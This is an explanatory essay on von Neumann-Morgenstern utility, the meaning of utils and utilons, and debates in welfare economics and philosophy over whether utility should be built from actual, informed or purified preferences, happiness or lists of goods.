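# Building utility functions from what people value, and the problem of mixing utilons, money and welfare

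## What does a utility number mean, and what is a utilon?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better or more preferred. Economists use utility functions to describe shoppers and investors, game theorists use them to describe players, and health services and charities use them to compare ways of spending a budget. Philosophers use them to state theories of what people ought to do. The numbers do not always measure the same thing in these settings. Some represent what a person would choose, others represent how happy a person feels or how well a life goes, and others are sums of money. Authors who need a number for an example, but do not want to say what it measures, often use utils or utilons, which are made-up units of utility with no fixed size until someone says what one unit is worth.

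Adding two utilities makes sense only if both are in the same unit, but people often add them when nobody has said what the unit is. Decision theory has the most exact account of what a utility number means, so it is a good place to start, although its account is narrower than the word "utility" suggests.

### From a ranking to a number

Suppose a person prefers a week by the sea to a weekend in the city, and a weekend in the city to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking because the preferred outcome always has the larger number. So do 1,000, 2 and −40, or any other three numbers in the same order. Any operation that keeps the order, such as cubing all three numbers, turns one correct set into another. The size of the gap between 1,000 and 2 has no meaning. Economists call such numbers ordinal utility. They are enough to explain which basket of goods a shopper picks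 when the result of every choice is certain.

Finding out where B lies between A and C takes more than a ranking of the three. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), got the extra information from a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The probabilities in their theory are objective chances, like those of a fair die, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the approach to a person's own degrees of belief.

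The usual modern form of the theory has four axioms about these preferences. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N. Continuity means that if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers. For example, someone who prefers L to M also prefers a 40% chance of L (otherwise N) to a 40% chance of M (otherwise N), and the same holds for any N and any percentage above zero. Independence is the axiom that rival theories most often drop.

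The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them in the following sense. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, work out the expected utility

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the person always prefers the lottery for which this figure is higher. The argument runs from the preferences to the numbers. Nobody has to carry the numbers in their head or aim at them, and a person who wants the week by the sea does not want it as a means to a further thing called utility.

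The three holidays show how the numbers come out. Give C the score 0 and A the score 1. Then offer the person a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. When p is close to 1 the person takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 the person takes B. Somewhere between lies a point of indifference, which the continuity axiom guarantees. If that point is 70%, B must score the same as the lottery:

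u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

An agent's choices reveal an exact utility only when the agent is indifferent between two options. A handful of other choices only confines the utility to a range, so many different functions can fit the same behaviour. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent who assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. This agent prefers a sure vanilla (5) to an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4), and prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to the sure vanilla. If the other two utilities stayed the same, the agent would make the same choices with any utility for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10.

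### Zeros, units and scales

The scores of 0 for C and 1 for A were arbitrary. If staying at home scores 20 and the sea scores 100, the same 70% gamble gives the city weekend a score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Each new score is the old one times 80, plus 20. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant and then adding the same constant to each is called a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change any choice. If each outcome's score goes from u to au + b, each lottery's expected utility goes from E to aE + b, because the probabilities add up to one. Since a is positive, the lottery with the highest expected utility still has the highest.

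Two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit. If v represents the same preferences as u, the person is still indifferent between B and the 70% gamble, so v(B) must lie 70% of the way from v(C) to v(A), just as u(B) lies 70% of the way from u(C) to u(A). The same reasoning applies to every other outcome. Squaring the scores, for example, changes 1, 0.7 and 0 to 1, 0.49 and 0. The order stays the same, but the 70% gamble is still worth 0.7, so it now scores higher than the sure weekend, though the person is indifferent between them.

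This means we can't learn anything about the person from the ratio of two utilities. On the first scale, A scores about 1.43 times as much as B. If we subtract 0.4 from every score, which is permissible, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so A now has twice the utility of B. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on every permissible scale. The step from B to A is three sevenths of the step from C to B on both the first scale (0.3 against 0.7) and the second (24 against 56).

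Temperature scales work the same way, and von Neumann and Morgenstern drew this comparison. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the reading, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, so the doubling doesn't mean the air is twice as hot. However, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25 on either scale.

Measurement theorists classify scales by how freely the numbers can be changed without changing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has an arbitrary zero and unit, but ratios of differences are meaningful. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so "twice as long" is true in both inches and centimetres. VNM utility is on an interval scale. If there are only two outcomes, only their order is meaningful,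 because there is no second difference to compare with the first.

A dimensioned quantity is a number with a unit, such as 2 metres. Changing the unit changes the number but not the quantity (2 metres is 200 centimetres), and two quantities can be added only when they are of the same kind and in the same unit.

Even the meaningful ratios describe only preferences among gambles. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an encyclopedia entry, states that the numbers are cardinal (their differences carry information) only in relation to the probabilities in lotteries. The 0.7 for a weekend in the city might reflect how much the person enjoys cities, a dislike of taking chances with a holiday, or both, and the gamble cannot separate these. The theorem also does not relate one person's unit to anyone else's, so adding scores across people needs a further argument.

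Differences in utility also need not be proportional to differences in a physical amount, or in money. Arbital gives the example of choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. Most people would refuse the gamble, although it is worth $5 more on average. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1,000,000 and 1.2 for $2,000,010 represent that preference, because the gamble then has an expected utility of 0.6, which is less than 1. These utilities already account for the declining value of additional dollars.

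### Four things called utility

The word "utility" has been used for four different quantities, which a woman who trains for a marathon and runs it can illustrate. Her decision utility for finishing is a number that represents her preferences, including which gambles she would take. She might, for example, accept a one in five chance of injury to get a place in the race. Her felt happiness during the four hours of running may be low. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and philosophers disagree on whether that consists in feelings, getting what she wants or something else, such as achievement. The fourth quantity is a money measure. She paid £60 to enter and might have paid £200, but the amount she would pay depends on how much money she has. These four quantities can rise and fall together, but their definitions don't require it.

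The oldest of these meanings concerns feelings. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was a matter of pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept his usage but gradually loosened it. In 1892 the American economist Irving Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, based the concept on the facts of human preference or decision. He thought an economist did not need to build a psychology or take sides on whether pleasure and pain alone determine conduct. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that by the 1930s and 1940s economists had rewritten their theory in terms of preferences and seemed to have permanently eliminated utility as a quantity.

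Von Neumann and Morgenstern almost immediately brought the quantity back under the old name. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a name*, Morgenstern in particular saw that the name was unfortunate because it suggested a nonexistent link with earlier economics, but nobody thought of a better one. Prominent economists, including Paul Samuelson and William Baumol, took their book to claim that the utility of the older economists had become measurable. The confusion is understandable and has lasted. Someone who learns that a theorem has put "utility" on a numerical scale will easily assume that the scale measures satisfaction.

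Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, later studied the difference between two of these meanings. An outcome's decision utility is its weight in a person's choices, and its experienced utility is its quality as pleasure or pain. Their first example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps with pain each time he uses it, but by the next morning he has forgotten and has no preference between the toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility for him despite their different experienced utilities.

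Evidence from people with ordinary memories matters more. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, viewers watched sixteen short, plotless films, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation), in versions of about 45 or 120 seconds. They moved a knob to report how they felt from moment to moment, then rated each film as a whole. These overall ratings correlated with the average of their reported feelings at the most intense moment and the last, at 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the analysis controlled for that average, the length of the film had almost no bearing on the rating.

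In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a random half of them. The added minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before it, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. People asked which of several episodes to repeat generally pick the one they remember most favourably. A utility function built from such choices can therefore assign higher utility to an episode with more discomfort. That is a strong reason not to treat decision utility as a measurement of happiness, though it doesn't settle which of the two a model should contain.

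Experienced utility and VNM utility also seem to differ in scale. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that feelings have a natural zero, the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as bathwater can feel neither hot nor cold. Their theory needs this zero because it adds up the scores of instants over time. Adding a constant to every instant's score would raise the total for a long episode more than for a short one, which could reverse their order. VNM utility has no natural zero. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) finds philosophical problems in two of the theory's axioms. These are Separability, under which a stretch of experience counts the same whatever comes before or after it, and Time Neutrality, under which it doesn't matter when the stretch occurs. Kahneman and his colleagues offer the measure only for cases in which a separate value judgement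 has already determined that experience is what matters.

### Utils and utilons

The util is the older of the two invented units, and Fisher seems to have coined it. His 1892 book, in substance his doctoral thesis from the year before, defines a util as the marginal utility (the utility of the last unit consumed) of a chosen good at a chosen quantity, for one person at one time. In his example, the hundredth loaf of bread is worth one util. If the eighty-fifth loaf is worth twice as much to the same person, it is worth two utils, and if the last gallon of oil is worth three times as much as the hundredth loaf, it is worth three. Fisher adds that a unit is useful only as a divisor, and that nobody could detect the change if every line in the universe doubled in length overnight.

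A loaf of bread gave the original util a definite size, but only for a single person. Later users of the word kept the unit but often forgot that the loaf defined it. Fisher could add the utils of separate loaves into a total because this part of the book assumes that the utility of each good depends only on the quantity of that good.

Fisher himself became unhappy with the vocabulary. Fisher (1918), in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?*, called "utility" a misleading term inherited from Bentham, because economists who use it have to tell the public that an overcoat is no more truly useful than a necklace. He thought "desirability" was hardly better, since it would have to apply to whiskey and prostitution. He proposed "wantability", measured in "wantabs", to mean only that people want a thing, whether or not they should, but neither word caught on.

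The first use of "utilon" is harder to date, but by April 2009 the word was familiar enough on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, that its founder used it without defining it. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky (2009) advises an imaginary billionaire to buy three things one at a time. For "warm fuzzies", the glow of having helped, the billionaire should anonymously give $10,000 to a struggling student. For status, they should give $100,000 to the most fashionable charity. They should then calculate, without sentiment, which charity offers the most "expected utilons per dollar" and give it at least twenty times what they spent on fuzzies.

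In this advice, a utilon is a unit of good done. It cannot be a unit of the billionaire's VNM utility, because that covers everything the billionaire cares about, including the glow and the status. The donor is meant to work out "some common scheme for converting outcomes to utilons", which the post does not supply. The missing scheme does not weaken the advice about motives, because keeping fuzzies separate from results is sensible under almost any scheme. But two donors with different schemes could follow the advice perfectly and give to different charities, and the word "utilon" would hide their disagreement.

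Reference works do not use "utilon" consistently. LessWrong's old wiki correctly defines the util or utilon as an arbitrary measure that takes on a concrete value only once a utility function has fixed the agent's preferences. But the same short entry then describes utility as how much a commodity increases welfare, and gives willingness to pay (the most a person would give up to get something) as one of its clearest examples, so it mixes three of the four meanings. One online dictionary, under *"util" meaning in English*, lists hedon and utilon as synonyms for a unit of satisfaction, whereas some LessWrong contributors use "hedon" only for pleasure and "utilon" for whatever a person values, pleasant or not.

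### Handling the numbers safely

*Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post by nyan_sandwich, gives the fullest set of warnings against misusing utility numbers. It opens with a wizard who turns the reader into a whale for a day, an event worth "10.3 Awesomes". That number means nothing on its own. The only valid operations on VNM utilities are averaging them over probabilities and comparing the results. nyan_sandwich treats anything else as a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data.

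A utility number is a ratio of differences, with a stated starting point and unit. Let the starting point be a normal day and the unit be the difference between a normal day and one with a tasty sandwich. If a day as a whale has a utility of 500, the person is indifferent between a sure sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of being a whale. This does not mean that 500 sandwiches in one day would be as good, since most of them would be unwelcome. The figure also constrains other choices. If the same person is indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain, then a certain sunny day must be as good as a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale.

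The post also warns that a utility belongs to an outcome as a whole, so the scores for sun and for a sandwich do not automatically add up to the score for a sunny day with a sandwich. They may add up if neither affects the value of the other, but someone has to check whether that is true of the person's preferences. The sign of a utility has no meaning either. A person facing three dreadful options can score the best at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at, say, 0.999, and the same scores could describe their choices among three pleasant lunches.

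Commenters accepted most of this and corrected some of the mathematics. One objected that goods people tire of cannot serve as units of distance. Another replied that the unit is a particular difference, in the way that the distance from Hawaii to the equator could be a unit of length, though "Hawaii" could not. A third disputed the author's claim that scoring from 0 to 1 makes utility "dimensionless". This commenter argued that the units cancel in a dimensionless figure such as the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict how fluids flow, whereas the author had only stopped writing them down. The objection is right about individual scores. Another commenter noted that the ratio of two differences is a pure number, but that ratio depends on three outcomes.

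In May 2013 another contributor to the forum suggested replacing "fifty utils" with "fifty degrees utility". "Fifty utils" sounds like an amount of stuff, so people are tempted to double it or add to it, whereas "degrees" would remind them of a thermometer. Some readers doubted that anyone made this mistake and did not want the forum to drift further from academic usage. A better objection was that "degrees utility", unlike "degrees Celsius", does not name a particular scale. Any two Celsius readings can be compared, but 54 degrees utility for one player in a game cannot be compared with 34 for another. The proposer conceded this, pointed out that "utils" has the same defect, and wondered whether bare numbers might be safest because they look unfinished.

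Another, more basic complaint was that some preferences fit no set of numbers, whatever the unit is called. For example, John might pick steak over beer, ice cream over steak, and beer over ice cream. The commenter who raised this thought that people who mean money or years of healthy life should say so.

An arbitrary utilon in a worked example is often harmless. For example, if one act yields 10 utilons for certain and another gives an even chance of 30 or 0, the agent should take the gamble, which has an expected value of 15. If we multiply every figure by 3 and add 50, the certain act is worth 80 and the gamble 95, so the gamble is still the better choice. But the claim that the gamble is 50% better would not survive the change, since 95 is only 19% more than 80. In a table of payoffs for a game, each player's numbers can go through a different transformation of this kind without affecting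 the strategies, as long as nobody compares or adds the payoffs of different players.

If the example uses VNM utilons, the scores already reflect the agent's attitude to risk, and the outcomes should include any regret about losing. A reader who favors 10 utilons for certain because of the gamble's risk or the possible regret is therefore counting those twice. Large numbers also imply specific preferences. If one gain is a million utilons above the present state and another is one utilon above it, the agent would give up the second for any chance of the first greater than one in a million. If the author adds that a utilon costs $5, or that a second person also gains ten utilons, the unit is no longer arbitrary, and the example needs an exchange rate that is not part of the meaning of "utilon".

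## Should a utility function be built from what people actually want?

Expected utility theory restricts the form of a person's preferences but not their content. Someone who would rather count blades of grass than see friends can satisfy all four axioms, as long as that preference is consistent with their choices among gambles.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle that shows that the axioms don't determine what a person should choose. A person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice but try for the larger prize in the second. Savage gave these answers himself, but came to see them as inconsistent by imagining a draw from 100 numbered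 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference because, within each choice, they pay the same whichever option the person picks. In both choices, the cautious option pays $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, while the bold one pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500,000 on the other ten. The independence axiom therefore requires a person to be cautious both times or bold both times. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the theory does not identify either pattern as the more rational.

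A model that only has to predict what shoppers buy can be based on their purchases. But a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient, or a charity choosing between programmes, needs numbers that track what is good for people, and consistency alone is not enough to produce them.

### Four sources of content

The main candidates for the basis of a utility function are what people actually prefer, what they would prefer if they were better informed, how happy they are, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Happiness and list theories specify in advance what is good for someone, while preference theories give a method for finding it out.

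Happiness has a strong claim because pleasure and pain matter to whoever feels them, whatever that person wants or believes. The man with amnesia who has no preference between his two toasters is still better off with the one that doesn't shock him. The hardest case for this view is the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that can give people any experiences they like for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and have real friends, not just feel as if they do. A defender of happiness can answer that people refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they know.

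A list of goods explains why a contented life of isolation and delusion seems worse than an ordinary one. It also gives a standard that does not fall when people lower their hopes. The list is harder to defend for someone who has everything on it and wants none of it, such as a recluse who finds friendship tedious. It is hard to say in what sense friendship is better for the recluse, even if we insist that it makes the recluse's life go better. Someone also has to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

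Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew everything relevant. Using them still defers to each person's own judgment while correcting for mistakes. However, nobody can observe these preferences, and there may be no fact about what they are. Actual preferences can be inferred from what people buy and how they answer surveys, but they are hard to defend when a person wants something only because of a mistake.

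These candidates often coincide, because most people want to be happy and healthy and to have friends. Which one we use matters only where they differ, and economists have measured how often happiness and choice diverge.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

Economists who use happiness surveys to estimate utility often assume that people choose whatever they think will make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a representative national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Across the questionnaires there were 13 hypothetical choices, such as one between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allows only six. Most respondents said both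 which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Others answered only one of these questions, so the researchers could check whether asking both distorted the answers.

The two answers matched 83% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly in one direction. Among Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time or friends, more people chose the money than predicted it would make them happier. In a choice between an apple and an orange, where the researchers expected happiness to be the only consideration, only 5% of the answers conflicted, with no clear direction. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% chose the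 practical career although they expected the other path to make them happier.

The students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects alone for 21%, and all twelve together for 41%. After their own happiness, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status had the most weight.

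When the researchers asked the students about such conflicts in their answers, only 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. This suggests most of these students were knowingly giving up some happiness for other things. It doesn't prove they were right to, since people are not reliable judges of their own errors, and some psychologists interpret similar conflicts as mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the happiness was only predicted. But the pattern seems to hold when the stakes are real. The researchers later studied medical students applying for hospital training posts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn’t Everything* reports that these students chose the option they expected to make them happier 70% to 80% of the time.

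*What Do People Want?* (2025), a more recent survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, covers far more of what people might want. It collected more than a million choices about 126 aspects of life from 3,358 people recruited online. Respondents rated the current level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as four more points on one aspect or five more on another, with everything else held fixed. The researchers used these choices to estimate the value of one extra point on each aspect. A point on aspects concerning family, financial security and health was typically worth between five and twenty times the average, and a point on the health of one's children was worth 67 times the average. A point on life satisfaction, the usual survey measure of well-being, was worth only about twice the average. A revised version, with 896 respondents and over half a million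 choices, again puts family, money and health first.

These multiples use one point on each respondent's own scale as the unit, and a point of "your children's health" may represent a bigger change than a point of "life satisfaction". When the researchers repeated the analysis with a unit that reflects how widely people's ratings vary, the ranking stayed broadly the same. Respondents may also have wanted to look like good parents, but the researchers estimate that an aspect's social desirability explains only 15% of the variation in its value. A harder problem is that respondents had to imagine their children becoming healthier while their own life satisfaction stayed the same, which is difficult.

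The 2012 survey found that happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, while the 2025 survey found that people value several other things much more than satisfaction. Both findings can be true because an option that is good for someone's family will usually make that person happier too, so happiness can predict the choice even when family is the reason for it. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues recognised this and thought that unmeasured factors probably inflated their estimate for happiness.

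### The case for actual preferences

If people knowingly trade happiness for other things, a planner who maximises happiness will sometimes overrule them. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, consider this a violation of autonomy. They propose a Deference Principle. Let a and b be two bundles of things that can happen to a person (income, health, length of life and so on), let R be the person's preferences, and let w be the welfare score. Then

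w(a, R) ≥ w(b, R) if and only if the person likes a at least as much as b.

Suppose Philippe prefers his present circumstances to those a new policy would bring, but the planner scores the new ones higher. The planner has then overruled Philippe's judgement about what makes his life go well. There is also a practical reason to use people's own preferences, since people usually know more than any planner about their own tastes and circumstances.

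However, even Adler and Decancq "launder" preferences before applying the principle. They remove preferences that are inconsistent or rest on misinformation, and possibly those that are ethically unacceptable, such as sadistic ones. They leave open exactly how laundering should work.

False beliefs are the clearest reason for laundering preferences. A woman who drinks from a glass because she thinks it holds gin does not benefit if it holds petrol. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude from such cases that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences, since a false belief can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for them. A defender of the preference view can reply that the woman wanted gin, not whatever was in the glass, so drinking the petrol frustrates her real preference. This reply works when the mistake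 is about a means to an end.

Building a utility function from what people want works less well when they misjudge how an outcome will feel. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied photography students choosing which prints to keep. The students did not expect that being free to change their minds would affect how much they liked their prints, and most wanted that freedom. But those who had it liked their prints less. The students may have wanted satisfying prints and misjudged how to get them, or they may have valued the freedom for its own sake, and their choices don't show which.

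The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live with long hardship often scale down their desires to what seems attainable. If a poor labourer has stopped wanting an education, a utility function based on actual preferences will give schooling a low value for that person, and a planner who follows it will spend the money elsewhere. More information may not change the labourer's preference, because the labourer may already know what schooling is.

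The evidence on how far people's wants adapt to their circumstances is mixed. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier lives and physically healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. This could be because people learn to care less about what they lack, or because people who care about their health look after it. In the 2025 survey, older respondents, whose health tends to be worse, valued an extra point of physical health more than younger ones did, which is evidence against adaptation on that one aspect. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but together they suggest that we cannot assume adaptation in every case.

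Not all adaptation is bad. A man who loses his sight and comes to care more about music has also adjusted his wants to his circumstances, and few people would want a model to ignore his new preference. To separate his case from the labourer's, we need some idea of which changes in a person's wants are losses. That idea will probably come from a view about what is good for people, such as a list of goods, and the preference theory was meant to avoid relying on such a view.

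Some preferences concern things that never affect the person's life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger, hoping that the stranger recovers, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger does recover, Parfit gets what he wanted, but his own life seems to go no better. The natural remedy is to count only preferences about a person's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. A mother who has lost touch with her son still wants him to be well, and many people would say that her life goes worse if he is not. In the 2025 survey, the aspects that people valued most included the health and happiness of their families, so a strict version of the remedy would exclude much of what they care about. Spiteful and meddling wishes also raise the question of whose preferences a shared model should count.

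A model of the mother's choices should include her concern for her son because it affects what she does. The boundary question matters only for a model of her welfare.

### What would a better-informed person want?

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a person's welfare depends on their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The woman with the glass truly prefers not to drink, because she would refuse if she knew what was in it.

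As it stands, the proposal gives odd results. A person who knew everything relevant would have no use for a guidebook, but an ordinary traveller may need one badly. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by proposing that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed person to want. The fully informed version of the traveller would want the actual traveller to have a guidebook.

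In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether such an adviser is possible. They argued that people cannot combine full knowledge of every life they might lead into one point of view. To compare life in a monastery with life as a touring musician, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has only ever lived in the monastery experiences it without knowing the alternatives, and an adviser who remembers touring can't experience it that way. The adviser's verdict might also depend on the order in which they try out the lives. Two equally well-informed advisers who started from the same person could then disagree, and the theory would need a way to decide between them that doesn't rely on more information.

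This criticism is weaker in everyday cases. We don't need full knowledge of every possible life to tell that a person would not knowingly drink petrol. A modest version of the theory corrects specific errors and leaves other preferences alone, which is roughly what a good doctor or financial adviser tries to do. It would not change the labourer's low hopes or the wish for the stranger's recovery, since neither has to involve a factual mistake.

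*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) answers recent objections from economists and philosophers of science, and argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Some philosophers instead use preferences only as evidence of welfare.

### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman is the best-known advocate of the evidential view. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), he argues that the best reason for policy to respond to people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit those people, and that there is otherwise little reason to satisfy them. He defines a preference as a person's overall ranking of the options, in light of everything the person considers relevant. Such a ranking is a good guide to welfare when it is self-interested, well informed and free of distortions such as inattention or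 addiction.

This account handles several of the hard cases well. The preference for the glass is not well informed, and the hope for the stranger's recovery is not self-interested, so neither is good evidence about the person's own welfare. Hausman also says policymakers can use the account whichever theory of welfare they accept.

That last feature has attracted the most criticism. We trust a thermometer because we have other ways of telling hot from cold. Similarly, we seem to need some other way of detecting welfare to know whether preferences are reliable evidence of it, and what counts as detecting welfare depends on the theory. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that their strategy does not yet fully solve the problem for welfare economics. If welfare is happiness, the 2012 survey shows that choices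 are a fairly good guide to it but favour money too much, and an analyst could correct for this bias. If welfare also includes a sense of purpose and control over one's life, some of that correction would be a mistake. A policymaker cannot tell which adjustment to make without choosing between these theories.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* examines the same difficulty. Even a policymaker who is neutral between theories of welfare needs some link between preferences and welfare. Hausman's account may be all that a policymaker needs where every plausible theory has the same implications, as with clean water or relief from severe pain, but it is much less useful where the theories conflict.

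### When people's choices conflict

So far we have assumed that each person has one set of preferences, however misguided. Experiments cast doubt on this. In a 1990 study that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or some money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. Being given a mug rather than offered one is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us which figure is wrong.

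Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to proceed without deciding. Under their rule, one option is better than another for a person if, roughly, that person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose one student has both of the median valuations. The student takes $10 over the mug and the mug over $2, whether choosing or selling, so the rule ranks $10 above the mug and the mug above $2. At $5 the student takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling, so the rule does not rank the two. Under weak assumptions these rankings cannot run in a circle, and they never contradict a choice the person makes consistently.

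The rule is so cautious that it doesn't resolve the cases where people most need help. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to discard choices that a person made when unable to pay attention or process the information properly. This resolves some of these cases, but the analyst now has to judge which choices were sound.

Perfectly consistent choices can also mislead. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky describe Norma, who would most like someone else to decide to give her a whole sum of money. When the decision is hers, she feels responsible and splits the money equally. If she is asked whether she would rather let another person give her everything, she feels responsible for that choice too, and splits the money again. A planner who studied only her choices would wrongly conclude that she likes equal shares best. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky propose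 combining choices with people's reports of their own mental states.

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct the preferences behind inconsistent choices, an approach Hausman calls preference purification. In one example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory. An analyst estimates how far the patient misweighted probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, removes both effects, and uses the corrected preferences to choose the treatment.

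Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test this assumption, they imagine Joe, who tends to pick whichever dessert is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, flawless reasoning and complete self-control. If purification is sound, SuperReasoner's choice between cream cake and fruit will not depend on the counter's layout and will reveal what Joe really prefers.

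But SuperReasoner might know everything about the pleasures of cake and the health benefits of fruit and still find that these facts do not make either one better overall. He would feel the same pull as Joe towards the dessert at the front, and he would break no rule of reasoning by following it. If we insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, he can comply by inventing a ranking, but we would have no reason to attribute that ranking to Joe.

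The argument doesn't count against every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for exactly the same electricity has made a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking. The choices involving the mug and the cake have no such ranking. Purification is therefore best justified when we already know what the person is trying to achieve.

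In his reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and little evidence behind them. He also questions the proposal that policy should make it easier for people to choose, rather than try to satisfy preferences an analyst has reconstructed. In their answer, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attacked.

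A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, and argues that structural rationality is enough to explain what purification is for. On a natural reading, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. We can then say that the students' two valuations of the mug don't fit together without imagining a perfect reasoner inside each student. This answers the psychological complaint, but it does less to settle what the mug is worth. A student could restore consistency by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between, just as someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's puzzle could become cautious both times or bold both times.

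### Is welfare discovered or constructed?

These arguments stem from a disagreement about what kind of thing a welfare score is. In Hausman's view, welfare exists before anyone measures it, so a preference can be good or bad evidence of it. Welfare also exists before measurement in theories that identify it with happiness or with a list of goods. In any of these views, if two careful indices of welfare give conflicting results, at least one of them is wrong.

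Others regard a welfare score as something people construct for a purpose, like voting rules. Elections follow strict rules about who may vote and how officials count the ballots, even though few people think an election measures a natural quantity called the will of the people. A government could likewise use an agreed procedure to decide how to survey people and weigh their answers, then use the results to settle disputes about spending. Bernheim takes a related position, defining welfare directly in terms of choice, without reference to well-being or to any objectives behind the choices.

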